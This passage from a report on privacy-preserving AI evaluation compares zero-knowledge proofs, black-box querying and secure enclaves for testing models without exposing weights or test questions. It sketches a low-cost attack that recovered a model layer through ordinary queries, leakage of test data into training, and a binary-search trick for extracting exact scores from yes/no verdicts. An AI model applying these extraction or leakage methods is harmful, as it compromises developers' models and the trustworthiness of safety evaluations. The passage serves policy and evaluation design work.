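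The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to make. Marleau and colleagues noted in their warhead review that zero-knowledge methods can confirm any computation, but that proving even a modest one can take hours or days. A large language model performs billions of calculations for each word. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the leading models, in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a question, proving the answers to all 4,157 questions in the WMDP benchmark would take one machine about 43 days, while the model could answer them in minutes.

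The method protects the model but not the test questions, which the developer sees when it runs the model and builds the proof. The proof cannot show that the developer kept those questions out of training, or that customers are getting the model that was tested. The method suits public benchmarks, where a buyer or regulator wants to know that the developer did not make up the score.

### Access through questions alone

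Most outside evaluators have only black-box access, meaning they send requests to the developer's servers and read the answers. The developer can limit the number of requests and block some subjects. Black-box access needs no special hardware and works with the largest models, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of running a test.

Letting evaluators query a model without giving them its weights protects the weights fairly well, though not completely. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 on ordinary requests to recover one layer from each of two small OpenAI models. One layer is far from a working copy, and developers then limited the feature that made the attack possible.

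The evaluator's questions have much less protection because they arrive on the developer's servers in readable form. Developers may promise not to store them, but the evaluator cannot check. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Those tests were public, so the study shows how easily questions get into training data but is weak evidence of whether developers break promises.

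| | Enclave, 2024 pilot | Enclave, 2026 pilot | Mathematical proof | Questions alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Public model, public questions | Private model, private questions | Private model; questions the developer can see | Questions the developer can see |
| What comes out | Result, to the researcher who ran the test | Model's answers, to the evaluator | Score or answers, with a proof | Model's answers, to the evaluator; a copy may stay with the developer |
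| Measured cost | 28 minutes, nearly all for human agreement | None published; the technical report cites Nvidia's figure of under 5% extra computing | Up to 15 minutes per run of the model | Ordinary running costs |
| Largest model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one Nvidia H100 processor | 13 billion parameters | Any model the developer hosts |
| Whom to trust | AMD, Nvidia and Microsoft | Intel, Nvidia and Google | The proof software; the developer, to use the same model in service | The developer with the questions; the evaluator with the answers |

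The human work may be harder to reduce than the computing. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in the 2026 pilot, as they had been in 2024. Larger models will add a technical problem because they run on many processors at once, and the timing of messages between those processors can reveal details of the model.

### When the verdict is the secret

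In a warhead inspection, a green light only confirms what the host has already declared, but a verdict on an AI model usually reveals something new. Suppose an enclave's output showed that an unreleased model had crossed the threshold for dangerous hacking ability, with no transcripts or details. A hacking unit would still know which model to ask for, a rival would know how far ahead the developer was, and an official who kept the result private could use it to bargain.

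Several verdicts that each reveal little can also reveal a detailed result when combined. Suppose a developer agrees to reveal only whether its model broke into more than a given number of 40 practice networks. An evaluator who can choose the number each time could ask whether it was more than 20, then, depending on the answer, more than 10 or more than 30, and keep narrowing the range. Six answers are enough to find the exact score. The developer can prevent this by refusing further questions, but only if it notices what the earlier answers revealed.

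Red-teamers need to see much more than a verdict, because they read an answer, notice something odd and change the next request. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes daily contact and frequent technical discussions with government testers at critical stages. A system that returns only a pass or fail result could not replace those exchanges.

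Even the 2026 pilot released more than a score. The enclave kept the questions and answers from Google, but AVERI's staff decrypted the transcripts and judged the model's answers themselves, including answers to questions about weapons. A program could grade the answers inside the enclave and release only the total, but the result would then depend on the program's ability to distinguish dangerous advice from confident nonsense.

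Hiding the answers from the developer also prevents it from fixing weaknesses that the evaluator does not disclose, and deprives it of logs that might show a tester using the model for real operations. An enclave can partly make up for this, because it runs only code that both sides have approved, and that code can block outside connections. This would stop a hacking unit from pointing the model at a foreign network during a test, but if the agreement let the answers out, the unit could still ask for attack code and use it elsewhere.

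None of these methods helps when an agency already has the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute test models with no guardrails, along with internal safety tools, according to CyberScoop. CAISI regularly receives similar versions. An agency with such a model can run any test it likes and keep every answer, so a barrier around someone else's evaluation would not withhold anything it wants. Only a use restriction that outsiders could check would help.
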